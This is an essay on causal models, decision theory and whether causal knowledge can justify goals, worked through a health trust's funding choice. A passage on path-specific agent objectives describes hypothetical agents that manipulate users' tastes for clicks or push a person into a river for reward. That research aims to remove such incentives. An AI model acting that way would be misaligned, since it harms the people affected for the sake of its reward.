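# Causal reasoning and the choice of goals when the goal is uncertain

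## What causes what, what to do, and what to aim at

*Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) describes practical reason as a general human capacity to settle by reflection how to act. Such reasoning uses knowledge of cause and effect, because people mostly act for the sake of what their actions bring about. It also needs a goal, because without one an agent has no basis for ranking those effects. Decision theorists have worked out in great detail how to combine causal knowledge with a goal. Philosophers agree far less about where the goal comes from, and about whether knowing how the world works can help an agent that doubts its goal.

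Take a health trust with money for one programme. Its staff have studied three, and they expect these effects:

| Programme | Life-years added | Years of severe pain relieved |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 100 | 20 |
| Pain clinic | 10 | 90 |
| General practice | 70 | 60 |

Even if the trustees accept every figure in the table, they cannot choose among the options without knowing the trust's purpose. Screening is best if the trust exists to lengthen lives, and the clinic is best if it exists to reduce pain. General practice is second best for both purposes and might appeal as a compromise, but trustees who do not know the purpose also do not know whether they want a compromise. Another study of the same effects would not help them, because it could only confirm figures they already accept.

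The trustees' choice is difficult partly because a different programme comes first in each column of the table. If one programme had come first in both, they could have funded it and postponed the argument about purpose. Doubt about a goal does no harm to a decision when the same action is best under every candidate goal.

### Three questions

The trustees want to answer three questions, each of which needs a different kind of answer. The causal question is what would happen if they funded a given programme. The decision question is which programme best serves a given goal. The question of ends is which goal the trust should have.

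Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who did much to create modern causal modelling, gives "What if we ban cigarettes?" as an example of a causal question in a note called *3 layer causal hierarchy*. The answer predicts the result of an action, and it is right or wrong depending on what happens when somebody acts. If the trust funds screening and gains 40 life-years when it expected 100, the prediction was wrong whatever the trustees cared about, and somebody who cared about neither pain nor death could have made a better one.

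People who work systematically on such questions use a causal model, a set of variables together with equations or a graph showing which variables directly affect which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and the state of the meat depends on the flame and on whether anyone has put the meat on. If somebody reaches in and sets the flame to low, overriding the igniter and the gas, the remaining equations imply that the meat comes out rare. If the flame is set to high, it comes out well done. The diner's preference does not appear in any of the equations. The trust's table is likewise what one gets by setting "programme funded" to each of its three values and reading off two effects.

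An answer to the decision question ranks actions relative to a goal. "Screening, if the goal is longer lives" and "the clinic, if the goal is less pain" are both complete answers, and they do not contradict each other. Decision theorists express the goal as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes that serve the goal better. A trust that cared only about longer lives could use the number of life-years added. When an action's outcome is uncertain, decision theorists multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results to get the action's expected utility. For this trust, an even chance of adding 100 life-years or none would have an expected utility of 50.

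The trust is certain of the consequences, and Thoma notes in *Decision Theory* that for such an agent the rule "maximise expected utility" reduces to "maximise utility". Thoma also explains that the rule prescribes no particular ends. Many theorists read it as an account of taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever they are. Others read it as a test of whether one's ends are coherent, which excludes some combinations of preferences without prescribing what to want.

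A high score under a goal gives someone who has that goal a reason to act, but it is not evidence that anyone should have the goal. Screening scores 100 on the life-years function and the clinic scores 90 on the pain function, but this does not make longer lives the more promising goal. If the trustees counted pain in months, the clinic would score 1,080, though nothing about the programmes or the patients would have changed. The zero point and the unit of a utility scale are free choices, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) makes clear, and without further assumptions an option has no absolute utility.

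The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate. Standard theory assumes that an agent can compare any two options. The entry questions whether a rational agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, which is close to the trust's own problem. Equating preference with choice, as some economists do, removes this doubt by definition but doesn't help the trustees decide whom to fund. The trust has to choose something, and on that definition it prefers whatever it chooses.

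The remaining question is what to aim at. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps bring about something else. Philosophers draw the same distinction for value. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) explains final value as the value a thing has "for its own sake" rather than for the sake of something else. An answer to this question has to name a final goal and give a reason for having it. "Less pain, because donors give generously to pain charities" fails because it makes pain relief a way to raise money and leaves open what the money is for.

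An action can help bring something about by being part of it, as well as by causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a musician who helps bring about the playing of a sonata by playing one measure of it. The trustees may discover that they want less pain because it is part of people's living well. A causal model of the three programmes would not show them this, because its arrows run from causes to effects, and a part does not cause its whole.

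It is harder to say what would make an answer to the question of ends correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* separates two puzzles that arise when someone asks how to check a list of supposedly intrinsic goods. One is how anybody could find out whether a thing has intrinsic value, and the other is what it is for a thing to have it. The trust's only difficulty with the causal question is finding out the answer, since everyone involved understands what it would mean for screening to add 100 life-years.

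### One sentence that hides all three

In ordinary speech, one sentence can answer all of these questions at once. A trustee who says "We should fund screening" may be making a prediction (screening would add 100 life-years), a comparison (that makes it the best of the three options for lengthening lives) and a commitment (the trust ought to aim at lengthening lives). Listening to the objections is the quickest way to find out which of these claims is in dispute. Someone who says "People won't turn up for the tests" is disputing the prediction, and someone who says "You looked at the wrong column, this budget is for pain" is disputing the comparison. Someone who asks "Why should long lives come before bearable ones?" is disputing the commitment, and a more accurate table would not answer them.

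In *Oughts and Ends*, the philosopher Stephen Finlay argues that an instrumental "ought" comes with an "in order that", which speakers often leave out. The trustee's full sentence is then "In order that people live longer, we should fund screening", and a colleague who wants the pain clinic can agree with it. Much more contentiously, Finlay extends the theory to the categorical "ought", the one that seems to bind people whatever their ends, and treats it as a special rhetorical use of the instrumental one. If he is right, "the trust ought to aim at longer lives" also depends on an unstated end, and trustees who want an "ought" with no end behind it are looking for something that does not exist. One can accept the theory for everyday advice about means and still resist extending it to the categorical "ought".

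The practical danger in the hidden sentence is unwarranted confidence. The trustee has excellent evidence for the prediction, and the comparison follows directly from the table, so the trustee states the whole sentence confidently, including the part for which nobody has offered any evidence.

A reason to pursue an end "transmits" to the means of achieving it. In an example from Way's *Instrumental Rationality*, someone who decides to give up smoking does well to stop buying cigarettes. The exact form of this principle is controversial. Way points out that having an end does not mean one ought to take wicked or crazy means to it. Raz, in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, traces much of the recent interest in the subject to arguments that reasons for means presuppose ends worth pursuing. If they do, screening's efficiency cannot make longer lives worth pursuing, because the case for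 screening already relies on their being worth pursuing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality describes a madman who wants above all to set off a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button is both necessary and sufficient for it. His causal knowledge is perfect, and his intention to press the button fits his aim. People who agree on all the facts about the button can still disagree about whether he ought to press it. Theories that derive all reasons from an agent's strongest desires imply that he ought to, while theories that derive reasons from what is independently valuable presumably imply that he ought not to.

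### Relevance and authority

It is still hard to deny that causal facts are relevant to the choice of a goal, in the sense that learning them can rightly change which goal an agent adopts or keeps. This is easy to confuse with the far stronger claim that causal facts settle the choice, so that an agent could work out which goal to have from those facts alone. Evidence of relevance is not enough to establish the stronger claim.

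Suppose a college can improve its policy only with unanimous approval, and the only way to get the reform through is to kill an old don who resists every change. One can argue, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry does, that this fact is a strong reason against improving the policy. Here a fact about means counts against an end, but it does so because killing people is wrong, so a reformer with no objection to murder could learn the same fact and still pursue the reform.

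Or suppose that the trustees lean towards longer lives because they imagine the extra years as healthy ones, and a follow-up study shows that most patients would spend them bedridden and in pain. The trustees might well change their minds. Wallace and Kiesewetter report a popular view that we should disregard desires that depend on factual error when working out what it is rational to do. Here too the study has its effect because the trustees already cared about years in good health. Elijah Millgram defends a related claim in *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*. He argues that finding out what the objects of our desires really are can show that the desires are incompatible, and that reason then requires a revision. This constrains our ends, but the incompatibility alone doesn't settle which desire we should revise.

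Here, a consideration has authority over a goal if it can give an agent a reason to adopt, keep or drop a final goal *beyond* the reasons that derive from goals the agent already has. The discovery about bedridden patients is plainly relevant, but it is doubtful that it has authority, because any reason it gives the trustees seems to derive entirely from their existing concern for health.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen turned this pattern into a general argument, whose premises appear in Crooked Timber's *Cohen on facts and principles* (2003). When a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does, and that explanation invokes a more ultimate principle that one would still hold if the fact were false. The chain of such principles soon ends in one that depends on no fact. Suppose the trustees adopt "relieve severe pain" because severe pain stops people from working. That fact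 supports the principle only if they also think that people should be able to work. They may think this because of a further principle, such as that people should be able to support their families, and so on until they reach a principle they would keep whatever the facts were.

The last premise, that the chain must end in a principle that depends on no fact, is the most disputable, since a trustee might stop instead at a firm judgement about one particular patient. But the distinction between relevance and authority depends only on the earlier steps. According to those steps, a fact can be necessary to the case for a goal without being sufficient on its own.

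Some philosophers will resist even that much. Those whom Wallace and Kiesewetter call externalists hold that reasons are features of an agent's situation and don't depend on what the agent already wants. They may think the fact that the clinic would end somebody's agony is reason enough to fund it. They could be right, in which case some facts do have authority over goals, but it wouldn't follow that causal facts do. In the causal model, funding the clinic reduces agony, but no variable or equation represents the badness of agony. Two people can therefore accept exactly the same model and disagree about how much the agony matters.

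The trustees also can't resolve the difficulty by picking a goal and pointing to how well they could serve it. If adopting a goal were enough to create reasons to take the means to it, people could create reasons at will by adopting goals they had no reason to adopt. Wallace and Kiesewetter note that philosophers call this bootstrapping and widely regard it as implausible.

People have long disputed how far causal knowledge can guide the choice of ends, and there are three main answers. The narrowest, usually traced to Hume and also associated with Weber, is that causal facts settle only the means. The second is that they also constrain ends, and can count against those that rest on a mistake or cannot be pursued together. The broadest is that people can reason about ends as they reason about anything else, and can have good or bad grounds for a final goal just as for a belief.

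## What a causal model can show about effects, interventions and pathways

All three answers assume that people can have causal knowledge, but they differ over what that knowledge can do for someone choosing an end. Judging between them requires knowing what a causal model contains and what its users can learn from it. The 100 life-years listed for screening in the trust's table were not observed directly but inferred from records of who came for the tests and who was alive some years later. Using such records to forecast what the money would do requires assumptions that the records cannot supply.

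### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines a structural causal model by four parts. The first two are the background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and the variables of interest. The third is a set of functions, one for each variable of interest, that computes its value from background variables and some of the other variables of interest. The fourth is a probability distribution over the background variables, which is the source of all chance in the model.

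A small model for the trust might have three variables of interest: whether a person is health-conscious (H), whether they attend screening (S), and whether they are alive ten years later (Y).

```
H ← U_H
S ← f_S(H, U_S)
Y ← f_Y(H, S, U_Y)
```

Health-conscious people are more likely to attend, and they also live longer for other reasons, so H appears in both of the lower lines. The term U_S covers everything else that affects attendance, such as a missed bus. The intervention do(S = 1) replaces the second line with "S ← 1" and leaves the other lines unchanged. Everyone then attends, whatever their habits, and the last line gives the resulting survival.

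Observing a value and setting it can support very different conclusions. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine two dice, of which an observer learns only the sum and the difference. If the observer sees that the sum is two, both dice must show one, so the difference must be zero (P(difference = 0 | sum = 2) = 1). If the observer instead reports the sum as two whatever the dice show, the chance that the difference is zero stays at one in six (P(difference = 0 | do(sum = 2)) = 1/6).

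Pearl's hierarchy sorts causal questions into three levels:

- Seeing, written P(y | x): how likely is survival among people who attended?
- Doing, written P(y | do(x)): how likely would survival be if the trust got everyone to attend? (Causal decision theorists use these probabilities to compute expected utility.)
- Imagining otherwise, written P(y_x | x′, y′): given that a patient stayed away and died, how likely is it that attending would have saved her?

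In one example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a drug looks beneficial in observational data but would do harm as an intervention on the whole population. It raises survival from 70% to 100% among patients with a natural resistance to a disease and lowers it from 30% to zero among those without it. Doctors prescribe it mainly for a symptom that only resistant patients show, so about 74% of the patients who take the drug survive, against 32% of those who don't. If a health official gave it to everybody, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if the official withdrew it altogether. These results are consistent because doctors were already giving the drug mostly to patients it helped. In counterfactual terms, it would have saved only about 2% of the untreated patients who died and killed about 89% of the untreated patients who lived.

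Anyone who knew the functions could calculate all of these figures, but researchers usually have only data, and data from one level do not in general determine the answers at the next. Suppose that half of all patients take a treatment, half recover, and the records show no association between the two. The treatment may be useless, but Bareinboim and colleagues construct a model with exactly the same records in which giving it to everyone would raise recovery from a half to three quarters. A randomised trial would tell these two cases apart. It could not distinguish a useless treatment from one that saves half of all patients and kills the other half, because half the patients in each arm would recover either way. A patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway if it was useless, but would have lived without it in the other case.

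Such cases are typical. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which implies that if a causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability that a lower level determines all the answers at a higher level is zero. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out" expresses the underlying idea.

### A gap of 10.4 points and an effect of 3.5

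The theorem rules out inference from data alone. With some knowledge of the graph, people can often get from seeing to doing, and the trust's screening records show how. Suppose they look like this:

| | Share of population | Attend screening | Ten-year survival, screened | Ten-year survival, unscreened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-conscious | 50% | 80% | 95% | 93% |
| Everyone else | 50% | 20% | 85% | 80% |

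Of every 1,000 people, 500 attend screening. Among them, 380 of the 400 health-conscious people and 85 of the 100 others survive, or 93.0% overall. Among the 500 who don't attend, 93 of the 100 health-conscious people and 320 of the 400 others survive, or 82.6% overall. The gap is 10.4 percentage points, although screening is associated with a gain of only 2 points among the health-conscious and 5 among the others. The rest of the gap arises because most attenders are health-conscious people who would have lived longer anyway. Statisticians call this confounding, and health-consciousness is the confounder.

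To find out what would happen if everybody attended, one weights each group by its share of the population instead of its share of the attenders. That gives 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 85 = 90% with universal screening and 0.5 × 93 + 0.5 × 80 = 86.5% with none, so the effect is 3.5 points. In general, for a treatment x, an outcome y and a set of measured variables z,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The last factor in the expansion of the ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) over z is P(z | x), and the correction only replaces that factor with P(z).

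The formula follows from the graph. If the graph is right, the probability of any combination of habits, attendance and survival is P(h) P(s | h) P(y | h, s), with one factor for each function in the model. Intervening on attendance removes its function, so we delete P(s | h) and sum the product of the other two factors over h. Bareinboim and colleagues call the general version the truncated factorisation. It works for every intervention in a model whose variables have no hidden common causes.

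*Sensitivity analysis for mistakenly adjusting for mediators in estimating total effect* sets out two conditions under which the adjustment can still succeed when some causes are hidden. The variables in z must block every "back-door" path, meaning every path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment, such as S ← H → Y. They must also not include anything the treatment affects. If the trust adjusted for whether doctors caught a cancer early, it would compare patients diagnosed at the same stage, which would hide much of the benefit it was trying to measure.

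Under the same assumptions, the trust can also answer some counterfactual questions. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives the typical case as the outcome that people who had one treatment would have had under another. Only a fifth of the trust's non-attenders are health-conscious, so screening them would raise their survival by 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.4 points, compared with a gain of 2.6 points for people who already attend. The trust should use the 4.4-point estimate when deciding whether to send reminders.

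Even a trust that has run a perfect trial can't answer some other counterfactual questions. If 90% of patients survive with screening and 86.5% survive without it, screening may have saved 35 people in every 1,000 and harmed nobody, or it may have saved 135 and killed 100 who would otherwise have lived. The trial results would be the same in both cases, but the difference would matter a good deal to a trustee who thinks that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one.

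All of this assumes that the trust recorded who was health-conscious. An effect is identifiable when the graph and the data together allow only one value for it, and a hidden confounder can make it unidentifiable. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models that share a graph with a hidden common cause and agree on every observable probability. The intervention produces the outcome with probability 1/8 in one model and 5/8 in the other.

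Data can still put bounds on an effect that they cannot identify. If the trust knows only who attended and who survived, it knows that 46.5% of the population did both. The half who stayed away might all have died if screened, or might all have lived, so survival under universal screening is between 46.5% and 96.5%. By similar reasoning, survival without any screening is between 41.3% and 91.3%. The effect is therefore between −44.8 and +55.2 percentage points, a range too wide to be much help in deciding how to spend a budget.

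### Measuring a pathway

The trustees might also ask how screening works. Suppose that the appointment frightens some smokers into giving up, so that 30% of people would smoke if nobody attended and 20% if everybody did. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple and somewhat against the facts, that smoking and survival have no common causes. Ten-year survival might then be:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
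|---|---|---|
| Screened | 82% | 92% |
| Unscreened | 76% | 91% |

These figures again average 90% and 86.5%, so the total effect is still 3.5 points. *Mechanisms and mediation in survival analysis* distinguishes three further effects, each isolating part of the mechanism.

The controlled direct effect is the difference that screening makes when an intervention holds smoking at the same level for everyone. It is 6 points if everyone smokes and 1 point if nobody does, so how much screening does apart from smoking depends on the level chosen.

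The natural direct effect does not require that choice. It compares survival with and without screening when each person smokes or abstains as they would have without screening. If everyone were screened but kept those smoking habits, 0.3 × 82 + 0.7 × 92 = 89% would survive. Without screening, 86.5% would survive, so this effect is 89 − 86.5 = 2.5 percentage points.

The natural indirect effect is the part of the effect that comes from the change in smoking. Bareinboim and colleagues define it by keeping the treatment in place and changing only the mediator, the variable through which part of the effect passes. In their notation it is the average of Y_{x, M_x} − Y_{x, M_x′}, where M_x′ is the value the mediator would have had under the other treatment. Here it is 90 − 89 = 1 point, and the direct and indirect parts add up to 3.5. If everybody were kept unscreened instead, the same change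 in smoking would add 1.5 points, because quitting helps the unscreened more, and the parts would no longer add up to 3.5.

A path-specific effect extends the idea to any set of arrows. Only the selected arrows carry the change in treatment. Every other arrow passes on the value that the variable at its start would have had without the change.

Identifying a more specific effect requires more assumptions. A trial of screening is enough to identify the total effect, and so is adjustment if the conditions hold. To identify the controlled direct effect, researchers must also account for whatever confounds smoking and survival, or randomise smoking. No experiment can directly produce the natural effects, because they concern people who attend screening but smoke as they would have if they had not attended. To estimate these effects, researchers have to assume something about how outcomes in one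 imagined situation relate to habits in another. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen show in *Causal inference with a graphical hierarchy* that different kinds of effect are identifiable under two rival families of causal model, one due to James Robins and one to Pearl. Researchers with the same data can therefore disagree about whether they can measure a pathway.

Even a perfect trial cannot measure some path-specific effects. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) explains that this happens when the treatment affects a variable that in turn affects the outcome by two routes, only one of which counts. Fright could be such a variable if it makes some people give up smoking and makes others avoid doctors. A trust that wanted to count only the effect through smoking would need to observe people who were frightened about smoking but calm about seeing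 a doctor.

### Deciding whether a pathway should count

Suppose the trust has resolved all of these difficulties and knows that exactly 1 of the 3.5 points comes from frightening people out of smoking. One trustee thinks a saved life counts the same however it was saved. Another thinks a public body should not scare people into good habits and wants to credit screening with only 2.5 points. They accept the same graph and figures, and measuring the pathway further would not settle their disagreement.

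Farquhar and colleagues study this problem in artificial agents. A system that recommends articles can get more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable, but its designers may not want it to get clicks that way. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "delicate" when it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to cause harm by deliberately manipulating it. A standard agent chooses actions by their total effect on its reward. An agent with a path-specific objective counts only the effects that do not pass through the delicate part, by calculating its reward as if that part had developed as it would under some default behaviour.

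In the simplest example, an agent has to fetch an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. The standard agent does this and gets 10. The path-specific agent evaluates each action under do(position = path), as though the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short route, and it has no incentive to pull them out. Its lower reward of 1 is intended, because the example assumes that the reward leaves out some of what the designers care about.

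In a simulation of article recommendations, the method slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, but their tastes drifted somewhat even when the system recommended articles at random. Removing the incentive to manipulate something keeps it safe only if it can also withstand unintended side effects.

The designers could not tell from the graph which arrow to cut. The path "Action → other person's position → time of arrival" describes both the agent that barges and an ambulance whose siren gets a pedestrian to step aside. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to treat as delicate "a complicated ethical decision". The designers also choose the default behaviour. They can compare an action with what a trustworthy policy would have done, with a forecast of how things usually develop, or with the delicate part frozen as it is now. Several earlier proposals are special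 cases of this framework, including some for agents that learn their goal while they act.

Arguments about discrimination can have the same structure. Loftus (2024) notes in *The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism* that the parties may disagree only about the strength of one pathway in a graph. Imagine a hospital that appoints 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women. Cardiology appoints 20% of its applicants and geriatrics 50%, regardless of sex, but two thirds of the women apply to cardiology, compared with a third of the men. Sex makes no difference when department is held fixed, so the whole 10-point gap runs through the choice of department.

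Whether the hospital has treated women unfairly depends on what one thinks of that route. People who regard the choice of department as the applicants' own affair will see nothing wrong, while those who suspect that the hospital steered women towards cardiology will want to count the route as unfair. A researcher could test that suspicion by adding a variable for steering to the model and measuring it, but the finding would matter only to people who already believe that steering makes the route unfair. Formal definitions of path-specific fairness can likewise constrain effects only along pathways that someone has already listed as unfair.

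Critics have also questioned whether an intervention on sex or race makes sense, since nobody can assign either in an experiment. Loftus accepts this as a reasonable criticism of causal models in particular. If the critics are right, there may be no well-defined effect to divide among the pathways, but people will still have to decide whether the hospital's treatment of women is fair.

### What someone who is confident is confident in

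A trustee who is "95% sure" of the 3.5 points might be sure of several different things. In *Causal inference in statistics* (2009), Pearl stresses that all causal claims depend on assumptions, and some of the assumptions behind a single figure can be much more secure than others.

More records can make the trustee more confident in the estimate. With records on 1,000 people in the proportions above, the usual 95% interval for the effect runs from about −1.3 to 8.3 points. With records on 100,000, it runs from about 3.0 to 4.0. Both intervals assume that health-consciousness is the only confounder. If richer people both attend more and live longer, the larger sample only gives a narrow interval around the wrong number. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) makes the general point that more of the same data will not remove confounding, which calls for expert knowledge or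 a different kind of data.

It is harder to be confident in the graph. In *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains*, Kungurtsev, Christov Moore and colleagues (2025) report that they could not find one paper on real data whose graph passed all of its own tests of conditional independence, and that the usual assumption of no hidden common causes rarely holds in practice. They conclude that only consistent evidence from several disciplines can support a definitive causal claim. That may be right about definitive claims, but the trust has to spend its money this year. Giving up on causal models and funding screening because people who attend it live longer would not help either. Loftus argues that people who use purely predictive models often draw causal conclusions from them anyway, without stating the assumptions that others could challenge.

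Or the trustee may be confident that the result will transfer to another place. In a town where only 20% of people are health-conscious, reweighting the groups gives an effect of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.4 points. This assumes that screening does as much for each group there as it did at home. It will do less if the town's hospital has no surgeons to treat what the tests find. A model holds fixed whatever it leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models notes that its equations for a gas grill assume enough oxygen for a flame.

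Being right about all of this would still give the trustees no new reason to care about ten-year survival.

Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition*, separate uncertainty about a causal effect that more observations might remove from uncertainty that they almost certainly will not. They start from a confidence set, which contains all the observable probabilities that the sample has not ruled out. For each member, they find the lowest and highest effect that any model with the given graph allows. Effects that lie in all of these ranges will probably remain possible however large the sample gets, while those that lie in only some may be ruled out as it grows.

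Suppose the trust knows that half the town attends screening, has not recorded who is health-conscious, and has a sample that places the gap in survival between 5 and 15 points. A gap of 5 allows any effect from −47.5 to 52.5, and a gap of 15 allows any from −42.5 to 57.5. All the ranges include the effects from −42.5 to 52.5, and therefore zero, so measuring the gap more precisely would not show whether screening helps or harms. The trust should ask people about their habits or run a trial rather than pay for a bigger survey with the same questions. If every range had been at or above zero, it could have chosen screening at once, and if every range had been below zero, it could have rejected it. The method assumes the graph is known, so it does not resolve the doubts of Kungurtsev and colleagues.

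An agent can sometimes reduce its uncertainty about the causal graph by acting. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to many causal models, intervenes, observes some of the results, and reweights each model by how probable those results were under it. Suppose the trustees give equal weight to two models, one in which a reminder letter brings a patient in with probability 0.6 and one in which the probability is 0.3. If they send one letter and the patient attends, the weights become two thirds and one third.

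An agent sometimes observes a result that none of its models allowed. Halpern and colleagues retell the story of a colonial governor who paid a bounty for dead cobras and ended up with more cobras, because people bred them and some escaped. To handle such surprises, they give the agent a conditional probability system, which specifies what it would believe after any observation, including one to which it had assigned zero probability.

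However, acting does not guarantee learning. In the other story from Halpern and colleagues, a tribe performs a ritual before every dawn because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun always rises and the tribe never skips a day, so it never sees evidence against its belief. They show that an agent's causal beliefs may remain wrong even after infinitely many interactions. A long record of successful predictions is therefore weaker evidence for an agent's causal beliefs than it seems if the agent has never tried acting differently.

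Utility is a variable in the framework and has its own equation. The agent can be wrong about what raises utility and can correct its beliefs. But the theory fixes which variable is utility from the start, and the rule for updating beliefs gives the agent no way to question whether it should raise a different one. For example, learning that bounties led people to breed snakes gave the governor no reason to stop wanting fewer snakes.

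### Values inside the model

One might object that goals shape every causal model from the beginning. The trust's table has a column for pain because someone thought pain mattered, but it has none for the hours patients spend on buses. The arrows also depend on the choice of variables. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, one variable is a direct cause of another only relative to a set of variables, and adding an intermediate step can turn a direct cause into an indirect one. Lange and Kording hold that a causal model may depend on the goals and perspective of the agent who uses it. In *Causal Fictionalism* (2023), Eagle describes the human sciences as a basis for improving people's lives, given some prior conception of wellbeing.

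Goals also affect how much evidence is enough. *Managing Values in Science* (Winsberg 2024) revives the philosopher Richard Rudner's argument that the threshold for accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. One may tolerate more doubt about whether a batch of belt buckles is sound than about whether a drug is free of poison. If funding a useless programme is three times as bad as passing over a useful one, the trust should treat screening as effective only when the probability that it works is above 75%. If passing over a useful programme is three times as bad, the threshold drops to 25%. Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that even a separate threshold for each hypothesis is too coarse, because how bad a mistake is depends on what people go on to do with the hypothesis, and a faulty buckle that is only embarrassing in a classroom can be fatal on a mountain.

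Winsberg goes further and argues that scientists cannot in practice list their values separately from their degrees of belief. If that is right, the trustees can't simply ask the staff which value judgements went into the table and substitute their own, because the staff made hundreds of small decisions about what to measure and what to ignore, and may be unable to reconstruct the preferences that would explain them.

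Most of this seems correct, and it means that causal models depend on goals, but not that they can justify those goals. If the staff measured life-years because they already cared about longer lives, the life-years column cannot be evidence that the trust should aim at longer lives. A demanding standard of proof also reflects someone's view of which mistakes are worse, and meeting the standard does not support that view. Winsberg too separates depending on goals from justifying them, since he identifies the values in science with the utilities of decision theory, which leaves open what anyone should want.

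The objection does show that a model can steer people towards a goal without giving them a reason for it. If the staff had never recorded pain, the trustees would have seen a one-column table with screening ranked first, and they might never have noticed that they had to choose a goal.

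## How expected utility turns a given goal into a choice

Suppose the trustees do notice the choice, argue about it, and agree to aim at longer lives for this year at least. Decision theory can now rank their options. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ_o P(o | do(a)) U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. The causal model supplies the first factor, the probability of each outcome if the trust takes the action. It does not supply the second, U(o), which is how much the outcome counts.

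The trust's original table gave averages. Suppose that screening depends on whether the hospital manages to hire a second surgeon:

| Programme | Probability | Life-years added | Years of severe pain relieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, surgeon hired | 3/4 | 120 | 24 |
| Screening, no surgeon | 1/4 | 40 | 8 |
| Pain clinic | 1 | 10 | 90 |
| General practice | 1 | 70 | 60 |

If utility is life-years added, screening scores 3/4 × 120 + 1/4 × 40 = 100 and ranks first. If utility is instead years of pain relieved, the same causal model gives screening a score of 3/4 × 24 + 1/4 × 8 = 20, which ranks last, and the clinic a score of 90, which ranks first.

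A third trustee has promised the town at least 60 extra life-years and cares only about keeping that promise. For this trustee, utility is 1 if the programme adds 60 or more and 0 otherwise, so expected utility is 1 for general practice, 0.75 for screening and 0 for the clinic. This trustee chooses general practice, while the first trustee chose a different programme from the same column. To fix a utility function, the trust has to decide whether life-years matter and how much the second 60 matter compared with the first 60.

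Trustees who doubt the causal model can average over several models. If they give this one a weight of 80% and give 20% to a rival in which screening adds only 20 life-years, screening's score falls to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84. Screening still scores higher than general practice as long as the rival's weight is below 37.5%. The philosopher David Lewis built a version of decision theory on this kind of averaging, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes. In it, an agent assigns probabilities to "dependency hypotheses". Each is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does now, so the agent needs to know what it cares about before it can list them.

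### Which probabilities belong in the formula

Decision theorists disagree about whether to use do(a) when calculating expected utility. Causal decision theorists use P(o | do(a)), the probability of the outcome if the agent makes the action happen. Evidential decision theorists use P(o | a), the probability of the outcome given that one learns the agent took the action.

Suppose someone in the trust's town dislikes screening so much that the appointment is worth keeping only if it raises their chance of surviving ten years by more than 6 points. In the trust's records, people who attend are 10.4 points more likely to survive than people who don't, so someone using those conditional probabilities would go. But attending itself raises the chance of survival by only 3.5 points on average, so under the interventional probabilities the appointment isn't worth keeping.

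Most evidential theorists would agree, on the grounds that people know their own habits and that neither the 2-point gain among the health-conscious nor the 5-point gain among everyone else is enough. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, describes this as the general strategy of sophisticated evidential theories, which in effect hold the confounders fixed. For example, if a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, an agent who already feels the urge to smoke learns nothing more about the gene by smoking.

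The two theories are harder to reconcile in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice people make, the evidential expected value of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The evidential expected value of taking both is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. A causal theorist replies that the contents of the boxes are already fixed. Whatever the probability p that the opaque box is full, taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more than taking one.

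Evidential theorists point out that people who take one box end up richer. Causal theorists answer that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality. Some philosophers argue that even in this problem, agents who know their own beliefs and desires have already learnt whatever their choice could tell them about the prediction. Others doubt that real agents know themselves that well. Vassend calls the debate over such cases a stalemate and argues for the causal theory from more ordinary cases, in which the best act is clearly one that will not influence the desired outcome. On Vassend's account, evidential theory can never rank such an act first.

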